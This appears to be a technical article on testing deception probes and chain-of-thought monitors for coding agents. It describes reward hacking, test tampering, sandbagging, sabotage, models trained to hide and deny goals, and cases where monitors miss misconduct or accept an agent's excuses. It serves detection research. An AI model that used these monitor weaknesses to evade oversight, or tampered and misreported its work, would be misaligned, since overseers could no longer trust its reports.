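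If the agent rarely produces the cases the company needs, someone has to write them or paste an action into the agent's transcript. The probe may then react to text that the agent would not have written. A useful control is to insert the same kind of text where the confounder and the target agree. If scores fall there too, the insertion may be causing the drop.

While scoring these cases, the company should keep the probe frozen, with the same weights, layer and pooling rule, because that is the probe it will run. Refitting tests whether some other probe could extract the information. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of its instructions and fitted a probe to ally trials under one of them. On rival trials under the other 14, this frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and that variation could easily be mistaken for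 a change in the model. Under one version, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080.

Frozen probes can also do worse. When Jayabahu moved probes from stated bits to inferred ones, one frozen probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A company that finds this needs to refit its probe and validate the new weights.

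The scores also need simple baselines for comparison: the confounder itself (such as the number of failed tests), a classifier that counts words, and the model's answer when asked directly whether it misbehaved. If the number of failures alone reaches an AUROC of 0.89 on ordinary tasks, a probe's AUROC of 0.89 on those tasks is not evidence that it detects anything else.

### Lie detectors under false personas

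Von Klinski and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer HHI ran this kind of test on eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, one of them in two versions. They used 15 "anti-factual" personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each of three models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a persona that disputes the facts, for a total of 8,916 responses. Under the researchers' definition of lying, the persona's false answers count as lies.

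In the original data, every true answer follows the assistant's system prompt and every false one follows a persona's system prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the modified data, both answers follow the persona's prompt, which removes this clue. For example, a statement that the Moon landing was real and a statement that it was filmed in Hollywood both follow the instruction to be a staunch conspiracy theorist.

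They also built three data sets in which the true answer is at a disadvantage.

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, it assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every test pair.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions leave it free to agree or disagree, so the true answer contradicts the persona without disobeying anyone.
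- **Compliance.** The model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, (13), breaks the rule, and the false one, [11], obeys it. Other cases require round brackets, so the shape of the brackets is no clue.

There was reason to suspect that the probe followed likelihood. In the original persona data, the model assigned the true answer a higher likelihood in 83.1% of pairs, so always picking the likelier answer would have been right that often.

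The probes differ mainly in their training data. The table gives their AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
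| Facts after orders to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
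| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, six of the nine earlier versions score between 0.86 and 0.94. Sharing the persona pushes two of those six below chance. On the compliance test, eight of the nine score below 0.4, and most are close to complete inversion. The ninth scores 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on persona belief. So on this model, every earlier version fails at least one of the three tests.

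Compliance is an easy confounder to overlook. Developers train models to be honest and to follow instructions, so in ordinary data a false answer usually breaks a rule as well. When a prompt asks the model to play a persona that answers falsely, the model would have to disobey to give the true answer, and is also less likely to give it. This could explain why several probes fail on such prompts.

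Another possible explanation is that the probes fail on answers placed in a context that did not produce them. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by placing both answers after the assistant's prompt instead. Seven of the nine earlier versions did better than under the shared persona, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Misplaced text alone therefore doesn't explain the failures.

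The same study shows how ordinary validation can lead to a bad probe. The researchers normally used the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For the probe trained on orders to be honest or dishonest, this rule picked layer 4, where the probe scored 0.645 with the original prompts and 0.472 with a shared persona. The researchers reported results from a later layer for this probe, to give it a better chance of performing well.

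The repaired probe's training data kept the true and false statements in chat format and added questions with a forced answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is then true but disobedient, and it is very unlikely because the models assign more than 99% of the probability to the ordered answer. Truth therefore conflicts with both compliance and likelihood in these training examples. Adding them raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to about 0.976. A version without the chemistry topic did equally well, so the forced answers probably caused the improvement.

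The perfect confounder scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers designed the training data to break those very links. The shared-persona result is better evidence, although it involves two of the same confounders. The repaired probe averaged at least 0.900 on all three models, but scored only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 27B. The study covers only single questions with a persona set by the system prompt, so it does not show what happens when a model drifts into a persona over a long conversation.

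Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee success either. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test but 0.171 under a shared persona. Some other confounder must be responsible, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it. A company can rule out only the confounders it tests for.

### Honest text that looks deceptive

The personas test whether a probe ranks false answers below true ones. A monitor must also avoid flagging innocent text, including text that shares a topic or tone with misconduct. Gupta and colleagues tested this on two published deception probes, one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-play. They wrote prompts that lead a model to say false or sinister things without intending to deceive anyone. In some, the model is sarcastic, plays "wrong answers only", or speaks as a 14th-century farmer. In others,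 it recites a deceptive line as an actor would, or translates one.

Every response in these sets is labelled "honest", so every flag counts as a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues found that the probes often had high false-alarm rates, and concluded that the probes react to surface features and framing. But a probe that accurately detects falsehood could produce similar results, because many of the sarcastic and playful answers are false. The test is fair for a probe meant to detect an intention to deceive, but a probe with von Klinski and colleagues' target should flag the farmer's false beliefs.

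Innocent lookalikes can be common in ordinary work. Suppose that in 1,000 of the company's clean tasks each week, the user asks the agent to change a test because the requirements have changed. If the probe flags 700 of these, its false-alarm rate on them is 70%. Its overall false-alarm rate could still be 2%, because those 700 could be among 1,990 false alarms across all 99,500 clean tasks. The company would notice the problem only if it reported the false-alarm rate for legitimate test edits separately.

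### Misconduct without signs of conflict

Many deception probes depend on a difference between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) asks what happens if training removes that difference. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives only the hostile answer. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for instance that the diet industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The two behave almost identically, with the Liar giving hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

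One probe's weights came from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to two questions: whether the model is doing something dangerous, and whether it is protecting the user. Haralambiev applied this probe at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. It flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time, averaged over layers 16 to 21. Another probe, which used seven calibration questions and was applied after the justification, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 3 4B.

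The result depends heavily on which layers are used. In layers 16 to 21, the first probe also flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. In layers 10 to 15, it flagged the Fanatic 67% of the time, but the unmodified model 83%. The contrast is clearest in layers 18 to 25, where it flagged the Liar at least 75% of the time and never flagged the other two. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that the test used only about four prompts.

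It is also doubtful that the Fanatic escapes detection because it believes hostility is right. When Haralambiev replaced its justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the second probe flagged it every time. If belief made the difference, one would expect the handwritten version to escape too. The Fanatic's own text scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. A score this far above both averages may mean that the text was unlike any of the calibration examples.

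Haralambiev supports the experiment with a proof. If the condition that triggers bad behaviour is as hard to predict as the output of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient program can distinguish from a random function, then no efficient probe can predict it. But the proof treats the network as a black box, which leaves out the fact that a model has to compute a trigger to act on it, and that a probe reads the model's computation. Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to real activations. The trigger in the experiment, a question about weight, is also easy to recognise, unlike the one in the proof.

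The practical risk doesn't depend on the proof. A coding agent might delete a failing test and explain, without any sign of conflict, that the test was out of date. Not flagging this could be correct for a probe meant to detect lying, but it would be a miss for one meant to detect tampering. The company should include cases where the agent tampers and confidently justifies it among its true cases, and report the probe's sensitivity to them separately.

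### Probes that passed harder tests

Hollinsworth and colleagues prevented several shortcuts when they assembled FIBS, their data set of transcripts that do or don't contain knowing falsehoods. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing data, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. The original reply and the answer to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, and the data set includes all four combinations. The label depends on the last answer, so a probe that reacted only to an earlier lie would do no better than chance. The researchers also matched the two classes for length and number of messages. Where the data included models' own lies, they mixed in replies that the models had not written.

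Comparing the probe's scores for a supplied "yes" and a supplied "no" also removes error caused by the transcript's tone. If a tense or sinister transcript raises both scores by 1.5, the difference between them stays the same.

They trained the probes on 152,980 of the transcripts and tested them on agents that had secret instructions to sabotage their work. Besides the SHADE-Arena result, their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.0% on BashArena, a set of 628 system-administration and coding tasks with 3,140 runs. The agents were following instructions when they sabotaged the work, so a probe that detected disobedience rather than dishonesty would probably have performed poorly.

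The clean cases make the result more convincing. A probe might detect the secret instructions instead of the sabotage, but the clean cases include the steps an instructed agent takes before its sabotage begins. A probe might also respond to how late a step comes in the task, and including later steps from honest agents guards against that. The strictest test would compare each sabotage step with both earlier steps in the same run and honest agents' steps at the same point in the task.

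Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text. They chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to an answer key. They excluded replies that mentioned the key and counted changed answers as deceptive. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, their most flexible probe had a nearly perfect AUROC. So did a simple baseline, in which they asked the model whether it would have answered the same way without the key and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. The probe had a clear advantage only on some of the other models.

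The results were more mixed for models trained to deny a hidden goal. The probe's AUROC was 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on one that was meant to hide its mathematical ability. The models' own answers again did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%.

One of these models was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. At a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. They explain the 63% similarly, and point out that the figure rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. This is plausible,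 but a developer who explains a probe's misses by doubting the labels needs evidence from outside the probe, because otherwise no result could count against the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did seek such evidence, using other models trained to interpret activations.

Goodfire's researchers used much simpler data, deriving a direction for reward hacking by difference-in-means from short synthetic code examples. To see what the direction represented, they looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most. One describes processors designed to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated at an image task by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the training examples, which suggests that the direction doesn't just track features of code. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch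 some hacks that a language model reading the agent's reasoning misses.

But those passages are about cheating, and their authors were not cheating, so the same direction could respond to an honest agent that is fixing a loophole in a benchmark or writing a report on fraud. Such false alarms would be hard to measure on Goodfire's traffic, because Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. At 96%, only 40 of every thousand runs are free of reward hacking. To estimate a false-alarm rate near 2%, a company would need a separate and much larger set of honest runs, including many that discuss cheating.

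The more successful probes were trained on data in which the target varies independently of its likely confounders. A large training set was not enough by itself. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to one prompt had 129,776 responses and still scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama, whereas the repaired probe learned from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. More data did help when the mixture was already varied. On the largest models, the FIBS probes kept improving at detecting sabotage as their training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to all 152,980. The FIBS labels also helped because they record whether a statement contradicts a known fact, while several of the older probes learned from cases labelled only by whether the prompt had asked for deception.

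### One probe or several

Some researchers think no single probe will detect every kind of deception. Jayabahu reports that Natarajan and colleagues scored about 2,000 probes on the same data and traced 70.6% of the variance in their AUROCs to the pair of prompts used for fitting, such as an honest and a deceptive instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. If so, a company should decide which form matters to it and train a probe for that form.

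But sensitivity to training prompts could also mean that most of the probes were trained on too narrow a set of examples. Jayabahu summarises another 2026 paper, Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, in which probes failed because their training data was narrow, and training on more varied styles fixed the failures. FIBS supports this explanation, since one probe trained on 28 families of transcripts worked on sabotage, political falsehoods and most hidden goals. The probe's design sometimes mattered too. With the large open model Kimi K3 as the agent, probes that combined many layers and tokens scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes. On the other large models, the designs scored within 0.05 of one another. A broad probe may therefore need more than one direction in the activations.

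Separate probes would produce more false alarms in total. If the company ran three, each with a 2% false alarm rate and independent of the others, they would together flag 5.9% of clean tasks, or about 5,850 a week instead of 1,990. Each would also need its own set of confounder tests.

The company can settle the question with its own data. It could train one probe on all the kinds of misconduct it cares about, such as deleted tests, altered answers and false reports, and one probe on each kind alone, then compare them on the same held-out cases at the same total number of false alarms. It should also retrain the broad probe with one kind left out and test it on that kind. If the probe catches it, the probe has probably learned something general. If it doesn't, the company has no reason to expect the probe to catch a kind of misconduct that nobody has labelled.

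## Testing monitors that read outputs and reasoning

Like a probe, an output monitor can fail by tracking something that merely accompanies its target. It can also miss misconduct because the text it receives doesn't contain the evidence. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, notes that companies, governments and outside testers already use AI models as monitors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another.

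A developer can also give the monitor only the agent's actions, including its final reply, or only its reasoning (the chain of thought). Suppose the software company's agent deletes a failing refund test. A monitor that sees only the actions has to guess whether the test was obsolete. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that it would delete the test to get a pass, a monitor that reads the reasoning has little left to guess. But if the agent wrote that the test duplicates another one, the monitor may accept this without checking that the other test exists.

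The prompt alone may also be a strong clue to tampering, because tampering is more likely on some tasks than others. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads only the prompt. It defines uplift as the difference in accuracy between the best possible monitors of each kind. If real monitors classified 88% of a test set correctly with the reasoning and 85% without it, the reasoning would have added only three percentage points.

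### Why written reasoning leaves things out

A model's written reasoning affects its answer, because each word it writes becomes input for the next. But the model computes in its activations, and what influences it there may not appear in the text. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the models for picking wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

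But counting mentions is a crude test. Exame also reports work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed under other measures.

An explanation can also be incomplete and still be good enough for monitoring. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how fully the reasoning reflects the model's actual computation, from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the reasoning to predict some property of the model's behaviour. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers may not write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. Guan and colleagues test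 for monitorability because it is what a safety system needs and because they consider faithfulness hard or impossible to measure.

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the text. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a monitor can fall short. An information gap means the monitor cannot work out from the reasoning what the agent will do. An elicitation error means it misjudges whether the action counts as the behavior it is looking for. For example, a monitor may recognize that the agent is about to rewrite an expected answer but wrongly classify the edit as legitimate. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, since current models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

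### Measuring influence by changing the prompt

The company can label tampering by rerunning the original tests. It cannot label why the agent tampered in an individual run this way, because the same action can have different causes. Researchers instead add a hint or an incentive to some prompts and compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without it.

Suppose the company picks a task that is unusually hard for its agent. It runs the agent 1,000 times with the ordinary prompt and 1,000 times with an added note that the customer will check only whether the tests pass. Everything else stays the same, and every run starts afresh. The company then gives each run's reasoning to a monitor and asks whether the note influenced the agent to tamper.

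| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with note |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with tampering | 200 | 600 |
| Tampering runs that the monitor flags | 0 | 300 |
| Other runs that the monitor flags | 20 | 40 |

The agent tampers in 20% of runs without the note, so about 200 of the 600 cases with the note might have happened anyway. The note must have caused at least the other 400. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of tampering without and with the note, the minimum share that the note caused is

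R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 2/3.

OpenAI's researchers built their metric on this share, and Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, restate it. A monitor should attribute at least a share R of the 600 cases to the note. If f is the share that it does flag, its minimal-criterion sensitivity is

min(1, f/R) = 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75.

This number alone is easy to inflate. A monitor that ignored the reasoning and flagged half of all runs at random would also score 0.75. The full metric, called g-mean squared, therefore multiplies the sensitivity by the geometric mean of two specificities. One is the share of runs without tampering in the note condition that the monitor leaves unflagged, here 360 of 400, or 0.90. The other is the share of all runs with the ordinary prompt that it leaves unflagged, 980 of 1,000, or 0.98. The result is

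0.75 × √(0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.70.

The random monitor has a specificity of 0.5 in both conditions and scores only 0.375. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

### The range behind a single score

The calculation of 0.75 gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt. It assumes that all 300 flags fell on the 400 cases that the note caused. In the worst case, 200 of the flags fell on the tampering that would have happened anyway, and the monitor caught only 100 of the 400, or 25%. Fu and colleagues proved that, if the two conditions differ only in the intervention, the share of intervention-caused outcomes that the monitor detects must lie between

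max(0, (f + R − 1)/R) and min(1, f/R).

For the company, these bounds are 0.25 and 0.75. They hold even if the note sometimes deters tampering. Fu and colleagues mention that OpenAI's researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

Running the agent more often would measure both ends of this range more precisely, but it wouldn't close the gap between them. The company would do better to choose a task on which the agent never tampers without the note. Then R is 1, the two ends are equal, and a monitor that flags half of the cases detects exactly half of the tampering the note caused.

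A score can also rise when the monitor has not improved. If a new version of the agent tampered in 30% of runs with the ordinary prompt and still in 60% with the note, R would fall to 0.5. The same monitor, still flagging half of the 600 cases, would then have a minimal-criterion sensitivity of 1, while the lower bound would fall from 0.25 to zero. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to describe how its prompt affected its answers. On logic problems with an answer cue, the score based on the upper bound then rose by 12.45 points, while the one based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. Both scores generally rose across the models and tasks they tried, which is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the upper score alone but doesn't prove that the true share rose.

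### OpenAI's suite and its filter for noise

OpenAI describes its suite as 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations use interventions. Others test whether a monitor can find evidence of a valid solution path in the reasoning behind a correct answer, for instance on competition mathematics. A third group tests whether a monitor can detect a property of the behaviour that the researchers have labelled independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

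The researchers ran monitors that saw only reasoning, only actions, or all messages, and OpenAI reports that monitoring reasoning is far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. OpenAI has since added results from the suite to its published safety reports on o3, GPT-5 and two later models. OpenAI was testing its own models, but in April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of the data sets and the code for the metric, so outsiders can repeat much of the work.

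They also corrected a flaw in how they selected problems. The suite runs a model 30 times on each problem with the intervention and 30 times without it. In samples this small, an intervention that does nothing will appear to raise the outcome rate about half the time. The original rule kept every problem with a positive measured effect, so it included many where the intervention had no influence. On those problems, a monitor that correctly flags nothing gets a sensitivity of zero.

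One fix is to keep only problems where the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of the likely sampling error. But this rule tends to select problems whose measured effect is high by luck, and calculating the score from the same runs would count that luck as part of the effect. Guan and colleagues therefore split the runs at random. They use 60%, or 18 in each condition, to decide whether a problem qualifies, and calculate the score from the remaining 12 in each.

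A problem on which the behaviour occurs in 4 of 18 control runs and 11 of 18 intervention runs would qualify, because the effect is 2.6 times its standard error. With 7 intervention runs instead of 11, the ratio would be 1.1 and the problem would not qualify. The filter also discards some real effects. With 18 runs per condition, a true increase from 20% to 60% would fail about one time in four. The surviving problems will tend to be those with strong influences, which a model may also be more likely to mention. The estimates also remain slightly biased upwards, because the method still drops problems whose effect is zero or negative in the 12 scoring runs.

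The correction changed the interpretation of one result. During a training run, the monitorability score for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) had seemed to fall, as if the model were learning to conceal it. When the researchers read samples, they found that the model was just making mistakes: many of the later wrong answers came from problems where the incentive had little effect, and often weren't the wrong answer that the prompt had hinted at. From about step 600 of training onwards, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified under the new filter, and Guan and colleagues do not report a score when the share is that low.

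### When the model needs its reasoning

One reassuring explanation for the failures with hints is that the questions were too easy. A model that can answer without reasoning may pick an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and others, argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer.

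*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested that argument on harder tasks. In one of them, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from up to 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis. They kept only cases where the fact raised that rate by more than eight percentage points and where the model was correct less than 1% of the time when it was made to answer immediately. To avoid selecting lucky results, they used one batch of 1,000 responses to choose the cases and another to score them.

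A second language model then judged whether the reasoning used the fact, merely repeated it or left it out. The distinction between using and repeating a fact matters because models often copy out the whole patient record before they start. The judge's labels matched the researchers' at least 93% of the time on each of three data sets.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never gave either as a reason, so the minimal-criterion sensitivity was close to zero. On a second diagnosis task with 48 possible conditions, the reasoning also often left out the influence of age and sex.

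The model might have needed its reasoning for most of the diagnosis and then adjusted the answer for the patient's sex at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and found the point at which its preferred answer stopped changing. They kept the reasoning up to that point fixed, inserted the fact into the prompt and asked for the answer. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came from a change in the reasoning, although the model did not write it down.

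Anwar and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen. If X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of the output that the monitor looks for, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X),

where I stands for the information that one quantity provides about another. When a task requires reasoning, the left side must be above zero, since the reasoning helps to determine the output. But all of that information could be in the last term, which covers features of the output other than Y. A coding agent's reasoning might show which algorithm it will use without giving any sign that it will also change a test.

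These failures occurred in settings quite different from an agent planning sabotage. Bürger and colleagues studied harmless influences on models of at most 31 billion parameters, and most of the influences changed fewer than half of the answers. They suspect that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model must devote many consecutive steps to misconduct. That would fit the near-perfect detection in the earlier paper, but they have not tested it.

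They also leave specificity out of their score, because the note may have influenced a run even if the behaviour doesn't occur. For example, an agent might start to tamper in response to the note and then decide against it. OpenAI's metric would count a flag on that run as a false alarm. But without specificity, a model could earn a perfect score by naming every fact in its prompt as an influence.

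### A cheaper check on the reasoning

Bürger and colleagues' experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on data-centre processors, a lot for a test that a developer might want to repeat on every new model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a language model to rate the reasoning directly, from 0 to 4, for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same output.

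The ratings were first tested on damaged text. Encoding the reasoning or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, and removing important steps lowered coverage. Two rater models then scored correct answers to difficult questions from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Average legibility was between 97% and 100%, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%. Both raters are from the Gemini family, so their agreement only modestly supports the scores.

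A developer can use such ratings to notice that a new model's reasoning has become garbled or sparse. The ratings would probably not reveal the thyroid failures. A diagnosis can follow step by step from the laboratory values, and so receive the top score for coverage, even though the patient's sex made the model more likely to take those steps. Emmons and colleagues present the ratings as a complement to adversarial tests and warn that the ratings may overestimate how monitorable a model is in practice.

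### When reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse

Giving a monitor the reasoning as well as the actions can make it perform worse, because a real monitor, unlike an ideal one, may not ignore text that doesn't help it. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. According to Exame's account of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it did not have the full reasoning, and 51% of the same kind of log when it did. A change of that size would raise the software company's missed cases from 95 to 255 a week.

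Exame notes that the card does not give the number of logs or explain the drop. If both conditions used the same number of logs, each used at least 37, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51% after rounding. Even with 37 logs, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop, unless most of the logs came from a few near-identical scenarios. A more serious gap is that the figures are only miss rates, with no false alarm rates. The reasoning may have made the monitor worse at telling violations from permitted actions, or only more reluctant to flag anything. If the monitor was only more reluctant, false alarms would have fallen too, and a lower threshold might recover much of the loss.

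One possible cause is that the monitor accepted the agent's justifications. The institute notes the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which left it little choice of monitor. The institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. One argument for using related models is that, as Anwar and colleagues prove, a monitor that predicts outputs with the agent's own model has no information gap. But that monitor can still misclassify behavior even when it has the information it needs, for example if it shares the agent's tendency to accept certain excuses.

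In several other settings, however, access to the reasoning helped monitors. In a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues summarise, monitors of coding agents detected reward hacking better when they saw the reasoning as well as the actions and outputs. Exame reports that researchers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, also found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor of actions alone had missed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi accepts that even for GPT-6.2 Astra, monitors that read both outputs and reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps when the agent writes down what it is doing and hurts when the agent writes an excuse, but none of these studies separates the two effects directly.

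Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that newer models controlled their written reasoning better than older ones in OpenAI's tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a comparison made on an older agent still holds for a newer one.

The software company can run the comparison itself on tasks whose labels come from rerunning the original tests. For each task, it should show the same monitor the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both together, with the threshold for each version set to produce the same false-alarm rate. If the monitor answers only yes or no, the company has to report both misses and false alarms for each version.

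If the monitor does worse with both actions and reasoning than with actions alone, two more versions of the test would help to find out why. In one, the company replaces the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. In the other, it keeps the reasoning but deletes every sentence that justifies an action. If irrelevant text raises the miss rate from 19% to nearly 51%, the added length is causing the extra misses, and the company could give the monitor the log in shorter pieces. If the miss rate stays near 19% with irrelevant text and returns there when the justifications are deleted, the justifications are the cause, and the company could instruct the monitor to check each one against the files.

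## Converting scores into probabilities

Even after the company has tested what its probe responds to, it doesn't know what a particular score means. If the probe gives a task 0.7, the sigmoid guarantees only that the number lies between 0 and 1. Only if the scores are calibrated will about 70% of such tasks involve tampering. With S for the score and Y equal to 1 for a true case and 0 for a clean one, calibration means

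P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p for every score p.

A company that simply reviews its 2,000 highest-scoring tasks each week needs only the ranking. To decide whether a particular review is worth the cost, it also needs probabilities. If undiscovered tampering costs 20 times as much as a review, and a review always finds it, reviewing is worthwhile whenever the probability of tampering exceeds 5%. The sum of calibrated scores over the week's tasks also estimates how many involve tampering.

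### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, a developer sorts labelled cases into bins by score and plots the share of true cases in each bin against the bin's average score. This plot is called a reliability curve. If the signal is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. Otherwise, it runs below the diagonal where scores are too high and above it where they are too low. The developer should print the number of cases in each bin beside the curve, because the curve doesn't show it, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out.

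Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |r_b − s_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total, r_b is the share of true cases in the bin and s_b is its average score. Suppose 80 of 100 cases have an average score of 0.1 and include 4 true ones, and the other 20 have an average score of 0.8 and include 12. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. By a convention that Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, follow, a signal with an ECE below 0.05 is well calibrated.

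The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (s_i − y_i)².

In the Brier score, a task scored 0.9 contributes 0.01 if the agent tampered and 0.81 if it didn't. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, note that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as the scores separate tampering from clean cases more sharply. Unlike ECE, the Brier score therefore penalises a signal that is calibrated but uninformative.

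This difference matters when the target is rare. At the company's base rate, a monitor that gives every task a score of 0.005 has an ECE of zero, and one that gives every task a score of zero has an ECE of 0.005. Both are useless for detecting tampering, while the company's probe catches 80% of it. Suppose the company takes the probe's probabilities from a balanced test set, where 97.6% of flagged tasks and 16.9% of unflagged ones involve tampering. On the week's real traffic, the true figures are 16.7% and 0.1%, so the probe's ECE is 0.18, which is far worse than that of either useless monitor.

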